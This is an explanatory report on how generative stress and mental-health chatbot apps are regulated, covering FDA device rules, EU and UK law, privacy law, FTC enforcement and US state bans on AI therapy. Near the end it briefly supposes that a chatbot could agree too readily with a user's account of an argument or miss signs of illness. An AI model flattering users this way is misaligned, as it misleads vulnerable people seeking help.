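None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later. Covington also notes that the new paper does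 not say which generative AI functions count as devices, which is what the maker of a stress chatbot most needs to know.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the two scales but insists that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition. Most stress apps would then not be regulated as devices. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Stress apps usually don't involve a doctor who could share that responsibility.

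### Why a designation is not approval

GAO stated on 20 November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. In September, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI.

Two companies advertise that their mental health chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review for narrow medical uses. The US Government Accountability Office cautions that this does not guarantee authorisation. The description fits the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority review when it applies for authorisation. The FDA can grant this designation before the decisive trials are finished, because at that stage it assesses whether the device could improve on existing care. Authorisation depends on whether the evidence supports the device's intended use.

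Consumers could also mistake participation in TEMPO, an FDA pilot programme, for approval. Participating companies can offer devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on patients' results. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides clinician-supervised CBT for anxiety or depression through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses being studied.

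| Status | What the FDA has decided |
|---|---|
| Wellness product | The agency will not examine it as a device |
| Breakthrough designation | The device is promising enough for faster review |
| TEMPO pilot | The company may offer it for certain supervised care while collecting data |
| Marketing authorisation | The company may sell it for a specific medical use |

The FDA has authorised other kinds of mental health software. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, lists four psychiatric programs cleared since 2024, none based on generative AI. One is Motivista, which treats certain symptoms of schizophrenia alongside regular care. Narrow programs with fixed content can therefore be authorised as medical devices, but no company has yet obtained authorisation for a generative chatbot.

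### Woebot and the cost of the device route

Woebot's maker tried to get a product authorised as a medical device. In 2021 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to its program for postpartum depression, but the company had not obtained authorisation by the time it retired its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the app was retired largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate LLMs.

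Woebot's scripted chatbot was relatively easy to describe to a regulator because people had written every line, but the market was moving to generative systems. Switching to one would have meant seeking authorisation for a type of product that the FDA had never authorised. Woebot is only one case, and competition from ChatGPT, which was free to use, may also have hurt it, so its closure doesn't show how much of the problem was regulation.

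Companies have a clear incentive to avoid having their apps regulated as medical devices, even leaving Woebot aside. The two trials that Public Citizen wants would need about 1,560 participants in total to have a good chance of detecting a small benefit over an active control. A company that promises only relaxation can release the same software without any trial.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said many companies were focusing on products that device rules didn't cover until the FDA clarified its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. So the current system discourages the companies most willing to test their products, while competitors with no evidence can keep selling theirs.

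### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, too, whether an app counts as a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker states. The Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, but not software intended for lifestyle and well-being. It would therefore normally cover an app sold as a treatment for anxiety disorder, but not one sold as a way to relax. The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's approved wording about living well with a disease. Because it covers alleviation as well as treatment, claiming that an app helps people with an anxiety disorder is riskier for a company in the EU than in the US.

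Once software counts as a medical device, its risk class determines who checks it. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. For most software in class I, the lowest class, the maker only has to declare that it meets the rules.

The regulation also requires makers to identify, estimate, reduce and monitor risks. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* argues that LLMs' general abilities conflict with this approach. A maker can list the ways a breathing timer might fail, but this is harder for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, which can also respond to questions about medicines, debts or a violent partner.

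The EU's AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. This rule applies whether or not an app is a medical device. A stress app therefore could not legally present its chatbot as a human counsellor.

The Act also has stricter duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act. One listed use is recognising emotions from biometric data, which might cover some stress estimators, depending on whether stress counts as an emotion. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as class IIa medical devices. They may never apply to an ordinary stress chatbot.

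The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has published guidance on digital mental health technology. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its purpose and how much the software does. A digital leaflet about anxiety is unlikely to count, but software that analyses a user's answers and provides personalised treatment probably does. These criteria are easier to apply to chatbots than the FDA's wellness policy, though a product whose maker promises only general well-being can still fall outside the rules.

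### Should more stress apps be medical devices?

At the FDA's meeting in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman, the president of a health research centre, argued that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed because the two overlap and vulnerable users can quickly move from mild problems to a crisis. The overlap between perceived stress and depression supports her argument, as do the signs of suicide risk in some conversations with the chatbot Ash.

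Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, defended wellness status at the same meeting. He argued that people are turning to generative AI because they can't get other help, and that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. He added that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. Such notices are useful, but they depend on users recognising that they need more than a wellness app.

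A better argument for treating stress apps as wellness products is that medical device rules could take cheap, mostly harmless apps off the market. A breathing app that lowers stress by one point on the PSS-10 may never earn enough to pay for a large trial. If it disappeared, some of its users would turn to ChatGPT, which the FDA does not currently oversee. Strict rules that apply only to purpose-built apps could therefore move people to products with fewer mental health safeguards.

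Some patient advocates would close that gap by regulating chatbots regardless of how companies market them. This would abandon the principle that the maker's intended use decides what is a device, and it would probably require a new law. Device status also has a drawback for users. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the committee that companies might use FDA authorisation as a defence when people they had harmed sought compensation.

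The maker's claim is a poorer guide to the risk of a generative chatbot than to that of a breathing recording, a difference both sides tend to overlook. The recording only leads the user through an exercise, whereas a chatbot's model will make the same mistakes whether the company advertises it for relaxation or for treatment. Regulators could therefore leave recordings and simple scripted exercises alone, require safety tests for every generative chatbot that offers emotional support, and demand trials from companies that claim to treat a disorder.

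Safety tests would cost far less than trials with 1,560 people. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed to the committee that companies give independent testers access to their chatbots to simulate crises and other difficult conversations. The FDA probably could not require this for apps that promise only relaxation, because Congress has excluded them from device law. Until that changes, regulation of these apps has to rely mainly on consumer protection law and state laws on AI therapy.

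## Privacy, advertising claims and laws on AI therapy

A company that keeps its stress app outside medical device law must still follow rules on personal data and advertising and, in a growing number of US states, laws on AI therapy. These rules matter most for apps with a chatbot, because users tell a chatbot personal details that an app playing recorded breathing exercises does not collect.

### Where a message goes

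Suppose a user types, "My manager moved the presentation and I'm scared I'll lose my job," after her watch recorded a raised heart rate overnight. In a typical generative app, several companies receive some of this information.

Her phone encrypts the message and sends it to the app company's server. Encryption stops strangers on the network from reading it, but the app company can still read it because its chatbot software needs the text. The server adds the system prompt, notes from earlier sessions and perhaps a summary of her sleep to her message, and sends everything to the company that runs the language model. How long that company keeps the text, and whether it may train new models on it, depends on a contract she will probably never see.

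The watch sends her heart data to its maker's app, which often keeps a copy on the maker's servers. With her permission, the stress app then gets the data from the phone's health data store or from the watch maker.

| Company | What it gets from the message | What it gets from the heart data |
|---|---|---|
| Watch maker | Nothing | The night's readings |
| App company | The full text | The readings or a summary |
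| Model provider | The full text, plus notes from earlier sessions | A summary, if the chatbot uses one |
| Analytics firm | Usually no text, but a record that she finished an exercise on work anxiety | Usually nothing |
| Cloud storage firm | Stored copies and backups | Stored copies and backups |

An analytics firm counts taps and screen views so that developers can see how people use the app. Its record includes the name of the exercise and an identifier for the user's phone, which together reveal much of what her message did, even though the record contains none of her words. If an advertising network gets the same identifier, it can link the exercise to her activity in other apps.

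Deleting a conversation may remove only the app company's main copy. Backups and the model provider's logs can last longer, and a court can require a company to keep data it promised to delete. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order lasted for months.

An app protects privacy most reliably by sending less data. It can process heart readings on the phone and pass on only a short statement, such as that the user slept 20% less than usual. It can also give analytics events neutral names, so that the firm that receives them learns that the user finished exercise 12 but not what the exercise was about.

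Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019), in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps for Depression and Smoking Cessation*, monitored the data that 36 popular apps sent. Twenty-nine sent data to Google or Facebook for advertising or analytics. Of the 28 that sent data to Google, only 12 disclosed it in their privacy policies. The study predates generative chatbots, so it doesn't cover what apps now send to model providers.

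### Which privacy laws apply

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health plans, most healthcare providers, firms that process health claims, and contractors that handle data for them. Whether it covers information depends on who holds it, however sensitive it is. HIPAA normally protects a therapist's note that a patient fears losing his job, but it normally doesn't protect the same information if he types it into a stress app he downloaded himself.

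HIPAA can apply when a clinic or health plan supplies the app, because the app company then works as a contractor for the clinic or plan. It may also apply when an employer supplies the app, depending on whether the app is part of the employer's health plan.

Some states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers vital signs, mental health information and conclusions about health that a company draws from other data. A stress score would therefore probably count, even one calculated from typing speed. Companies need consent to collect more health data than the service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it, and users can sue companies that break these rules.

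California extended its medical confidentiality law to apps that collect information about a diagnosed or inferred mental disorder and market themselves as facilitating mental health services. An app that promises only relaxation may fall outside this law, as it does device law. A new Vermont law tightens the rules for data brokers, which trade in information about people they have no direct dealings with. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026) reports that the law's main provisions take effect in January 2027.

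The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects health data regardless of who holds it. A consumer app usually needs the user's explicit consent to process such data, may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must provide a copy or delete the data on request, with some exceptions. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, so a record of someone's stress exercises could well count as health data too. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data.

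Explicit consent is a weak safeguard for people who open an app when they are anxious and tap whatever button leads to the exercise. The EU's limit on what data companies may collect probably protects them better.

### BetterHelp

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to stress apps whether or not HIPAA does. Its best-known case on mental health data concerns BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online.

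BetterHelp asked new users to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the company promised to keep this information private but used some of it for advertising. In 2017 and 2018 it uploaded more than seven million email addresses of users and visitors to Facebook, which matched over four million of them to Facebook accounts. BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had reported having therapy before, so that Facebook could show advertisements to similar people.

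BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, turning each one into a string of meaningless characters. But the same address always produces the same string, so Facebook could hash its own users' addresses and identify people from the matches.

Signing up for BetterHelp was itself a sign that someone wanted help, so Facebook could learn something private about a person without seeing a therapy session. The FTC also objected to a HIPAA seal on BetterHelp's website. The seal implied that the company met HIPAA's requirements, but no government agency had checked this.

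BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC banned it from sharing health data for advertising. In 2024 the FTC began sending refunds to about 800,000 people, averaging just under $10 each. Because the payment was less than 1% of BetterHelp's annual revenue of around $1 billion, the advertising restrictions may have mattered more than the money.

A stress app with a chatbot could make the same mistake by promising that conversations are private while its analytics events reveal their topics. Since July 2024, the FTC's revised Health Breach Notification Rule has expressly covered many health apps outside HIPAA. It treats sharing health data without the user's permission as a breach, which the company must report to the user and the FTC.

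### Claims about benefits

The FTC also requires companies to have sound scientific evidence for health claims, which usually means randomised trials. This standard of evidence is stricter than the one device law applies to wellness apps. In 2016, the maker of the brain-training app Lumosity paid $2 million to settle charges that it had advertised benefits for memory and everyday performance without enough evidence.

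If the makers of MEM-STRESS advertised that their chatbot cuts stress by 14%, the claim would be misleading. Stress did fall by that much among its users, but the drop was not significantly larger than in the comparison group.

Calling a chatbot a therapist is risky for a similar reason. In an order finalized in 2025, the FTC required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency said DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that advertises an AI therapist should expect the FTC to ask whether it has tested its chatbot against human therapists.

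In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. The same questions would apply to a stress chatbot, although none of the seven companies mainly makes stress apps. The inquiry does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

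### What the state bans forbid

States have gone further than the FTC by regulating AI therapy directly, but published counts of their laws differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six, adding Utah and omitting Colorado and Maine.

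Moen included only laws that could be checked in official texts, which may explain why two laws are missing. Maine's governor signed the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082* (2026) on 13 April, and Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) on 3 June. Utah doesn't belong on a list of bans because it permits and regulates mental health chatbots.

The word "ban" also covers quite different rules. The table's entry for Maine is based on information from the law firm Orrick, and its entry for Tennessee is based on Moen and LexBlog (2026).

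| State and start date | What companies may not do | Consequences | Exemptions that matter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Offer or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation | Public self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy |
| Maine, July 2026 | Offer or advertise AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Possible unfair trade practice | Approved research, federally authorised tools |
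| Rhode Island, June 2026 | The same as in Illinois | State investigation, but no fine specified for this offence | Public self-help materials, FDA-cleared tools, approved research |
| Vermont, June 2026 | Offer or advertise mental health services unless a professional provides them | Action by the attorney general, private lawsuits | Approved research |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Claim that an AI provides professional mental health care, or offer one programmed to do so | Up to $15,000 per violation | Self-help products that do not purport to be professional care |
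| Colorado, August 2026 | Claim that an AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed professional | Consumer protection law | Wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat disorders and carry a disclaimer |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Claim that an AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, private lawsuits | Not needed by apps that make no such claim |

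Colorado and Tennessee therefore restrict only what companies claim, while the other five states also restrict the service itself. Neither count of therapy laws includes Nebraska, but Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska has also barred conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

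Sources also give different start dates. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists January 2027 as the start date for Rhode Island's therapy law, but that law took effect when it passed. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives the January date for a separate law on companion chatbots.

### Does a stress app provide therapy?

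Whether Illinois law treats a stress-reduction chatbot as therapy depends on the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. A chatbot that makes people less stressed arguably improves their mental health. The act exempts self-help material, which clearly includes a breathing recording, but it is less clear whether a conversation that a model generates as it goes counts as "material".

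The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois act but leaves out the word "improve". An app for people without a disorder therefore faces less legal risk in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) exempts self-help "products", a term that fits software better. But professional care in Nevada includes preventing mental illness, so a company that advertises its stress app as a way to prevent depression could lose the exemption.

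The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) defines mental health services as requiring both therapeutic communication and a therapeutic decision, meaning a final clinical decision about diagnosis or treatment. This definition limits the reach of a law that looks like the strictest for stress apps because it has no self-help exemption. A chatbot that guides people through a reappraisal exercise makes no therapeutic decision, unless a court regards choosing the exercise as one, so a company that relies on this reading risks lawsuits.

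Colorado's law is the clearest about stress apps. It explicitly exempts tools such as breathing exercises, mindfulness, journaling and coaching, as long as the product does not diagnose or treat disorders and conspicuously discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. But the exemption is too generous in also freeing these apps from the same section's ban on claiming that an AI keeps data as confidential as a therapist would. The FTC could still act against a false promise of confidentiality.

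Several of these laws also limit what therapists may do with AI. Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist there could not use a stress estimator on a client, although a company can sell the same estimator directly to consumers. But Rhode Island lets AI talk to clients who have consented and have an established relationship with the professional.

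### One app in Illinois, Utah and California

Suppose a company sells an app with breathing recordings, a stress score from the user's watch and a generative chatbot called Mia, which remembers earlier conversations. The company advertises Mia as "your AI therapist for stress". The free version shows advertisements based on what users tell Mia.

In Illinois, the company has to drop the word "therapist" because no licensed professional conducts the conversations. It can keep the recordings and the stress score, but it is unclear whether it can keep Mia. The safer choice would be to switch Mia off for users in Illinois or replace it with scripted exercises. A riskier one would be to call Mia a self-help tool and wait for the state to clarify the law. Hiring a psychologist to supervise Mia would not help, because the psychologist could not lawfully let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with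 clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation, and the act doesn't specify whether a violation is one advertisement, one user or one conversation.

Utah would let the company keep offering Mia. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Mia meets this definition because of its advertisement. If the company called Mia a stress coach instead, the law might not apply, but users could still believe that Mia helps with anxiety, so the company would be wise to comply anyway.

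Mia must disclose that it is an AI before a user's first conversation, at the start of a conversation when the user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, and it must stop choosing advertisements based on what users type. Mia may promote a product only if it labels the promotion as an advertisement and discloses any sponsorship.

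The company can still send health information to the model provider if the chatbot needs it to work. Both companies must then follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA applied to them, which closes much of the gap in federal law. The wording is flawed, however, because the ban on sharing covers health information and all other user input, but the exceptions mention only health information. Taken literally, it would let the company send the model provider a message about panic but not one about the weather, though a court would probably not read it that way.

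The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $2,500 per violation, and a court can also make a company give up money it earned by breaking the law. The law offers some legal protection to companies that maintain a safety policy for their chatbot. To qualify, they must also document the underlying model, its training data and how they collect and share users' data, according to the National Law Review. This gives companies a reason to record facts that regulators and researchers often can't get.

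The California Legislature's law *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some others but has no exemption for wellness apps. Mia has a name, remembers users and comforts them, so the company should assume that the law applies.

Mia may then talk to users only if the company has a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis line. The company must publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If users could mistake Mia for a human, the company must tell them it is an AI. It must always tell users it knows to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A separate state law bars AI products from implying that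 a licensed health professional is giving the advice, so the word "therapist" is a problem in California too.

From July 2027, the company must also report each year how many crisis referrals it issued. The number will be hard to interpret because most referrals would probably go to people who are not at risk, a company could raise the total by lowering the detector's threshold, and the total leaves out anyone the detector missed.

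Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A thousand users each injured by one violation could together claim at least $1 million, which may worry a small company more than an occasional fine.

After these changes, Mia would be a clearly labelled self-help chatbot with a crisis protocol and no targeted advertising, and it might be unavailable in Illinois. These are improvements, but none of the three laws requires the company to show that Mia reduces stress. Mia could also still agree too readily with a user's account of an argument or miss a sign of illness.

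More states are adopting California's approach than Illinois's. Moen counts twelve laws on companion chatbots in eleven states. These laws generally require crisis referrals and a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Some focus on young people. The Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* describes one that followed concern about chatbots' role in several suicides.

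### The case for bans

Supporters argue that the word "therapist" implies something that a chatbot cannot provide. People who see a licensed therapist can complain to a state board, which can discipline the therapist or take away the licence, but a chatbot has no licence. *AI regulation in Nevada*, a statement by the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV), accuses AI platforms of offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability.

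The risk to users is a strong argument against misleading claims. A user who believes that a therapist oversees an app may trust bad advice and put off seeing a doctor. Banning such claims would barely burden honest companies, because they can offer the same exercises under an accurate description.

Social workers and therapists also have a financial interest in keeping AI out of therapy. One stated aim of the Illinois law was to protect the jobs of the state's "qualified behavioral health providers", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025). The safety argument may still be right, but protecting jobs is a poor reason to keep an app from someone who would not have seen a therapist anyway.

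### The case against them

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment and discourage innovation. The trials of Therabot and Kai offer some evidence that chatbots can help people with symptoms. But a company would have to prove safety and effectiveness to the FDA, and none has yet done so for a generative mental health chatbot. For everyday stress, the benefits in trials are small, so someone who loses access to a chatbot but keeps the exercises may not lose much.

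A more serious objection to bans is that, like strict device rules, they may push people towards general-purpose chatbots. Nevada's ban covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide professional care, so it probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

Companies have already responded to the Illinois law in different ways. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Slingshot AI had blocked its chatbot Ash in the state and was telling people there that the law left unregulated chatbots free to do harm. Earkick kept its chatbot available but stopped describing it in medical terms.

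It is harder to find out what happened to the users. Those who lost Ash may have switched to ChatGPT, found a therapist, talked to a friend or done nothing. Researchers could survey people in Illinois and in neighbouring states without a ban, before and after such laws take effect, and compare changes in chatbot use, therapy visits and stress. Without a study like this, neither side can show that the bans help or harm people.

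Bans can also make it harder to gather evidence. The Illinois act has no research exemption, though a later state bill proposed a limited one for clinical studies. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont included exemptions for approved research from the start, which makes more sense for a technology whose benefits are still uncertain.

Before Utah wrote its chatbot law, the state's AI office consulted interested groups and made an agreement with the provider of a mental health chatbot for students, under a programme that relaxes some rules during product testing. Both steps helped shape the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. For stress apps, Utah's limits on data use and California's crisis protocol are better models than a ban because they address specific risks and apply even if a company avoids the word "therapy" in its advertisements. However, it is not entirely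 clear which stress apps the two states' definitions cover.

### Could federal law override the states?

Companies that sell one app nationwide must deal with all these definitions, and some want a single federal rule. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposed national law that would override many state rules but leave child safety protections in place.

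An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a law overriding the state law, or a court would have to strike it down. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy as of 25 October 2026.

The therapy bans may be harder to challenge than other AI laws because, as Becker's Behavioral Health notes, they rely largely on the states' well-established authority to license mental health professionals. California's rules for minors resemble the child safety laws that the executive order would spare, but its rules for adults have no such protection. A stress app company that builds in a crisis protocol and strict limits on data use would lose little if Congress later overrode the state laws, because its users need both anyway.
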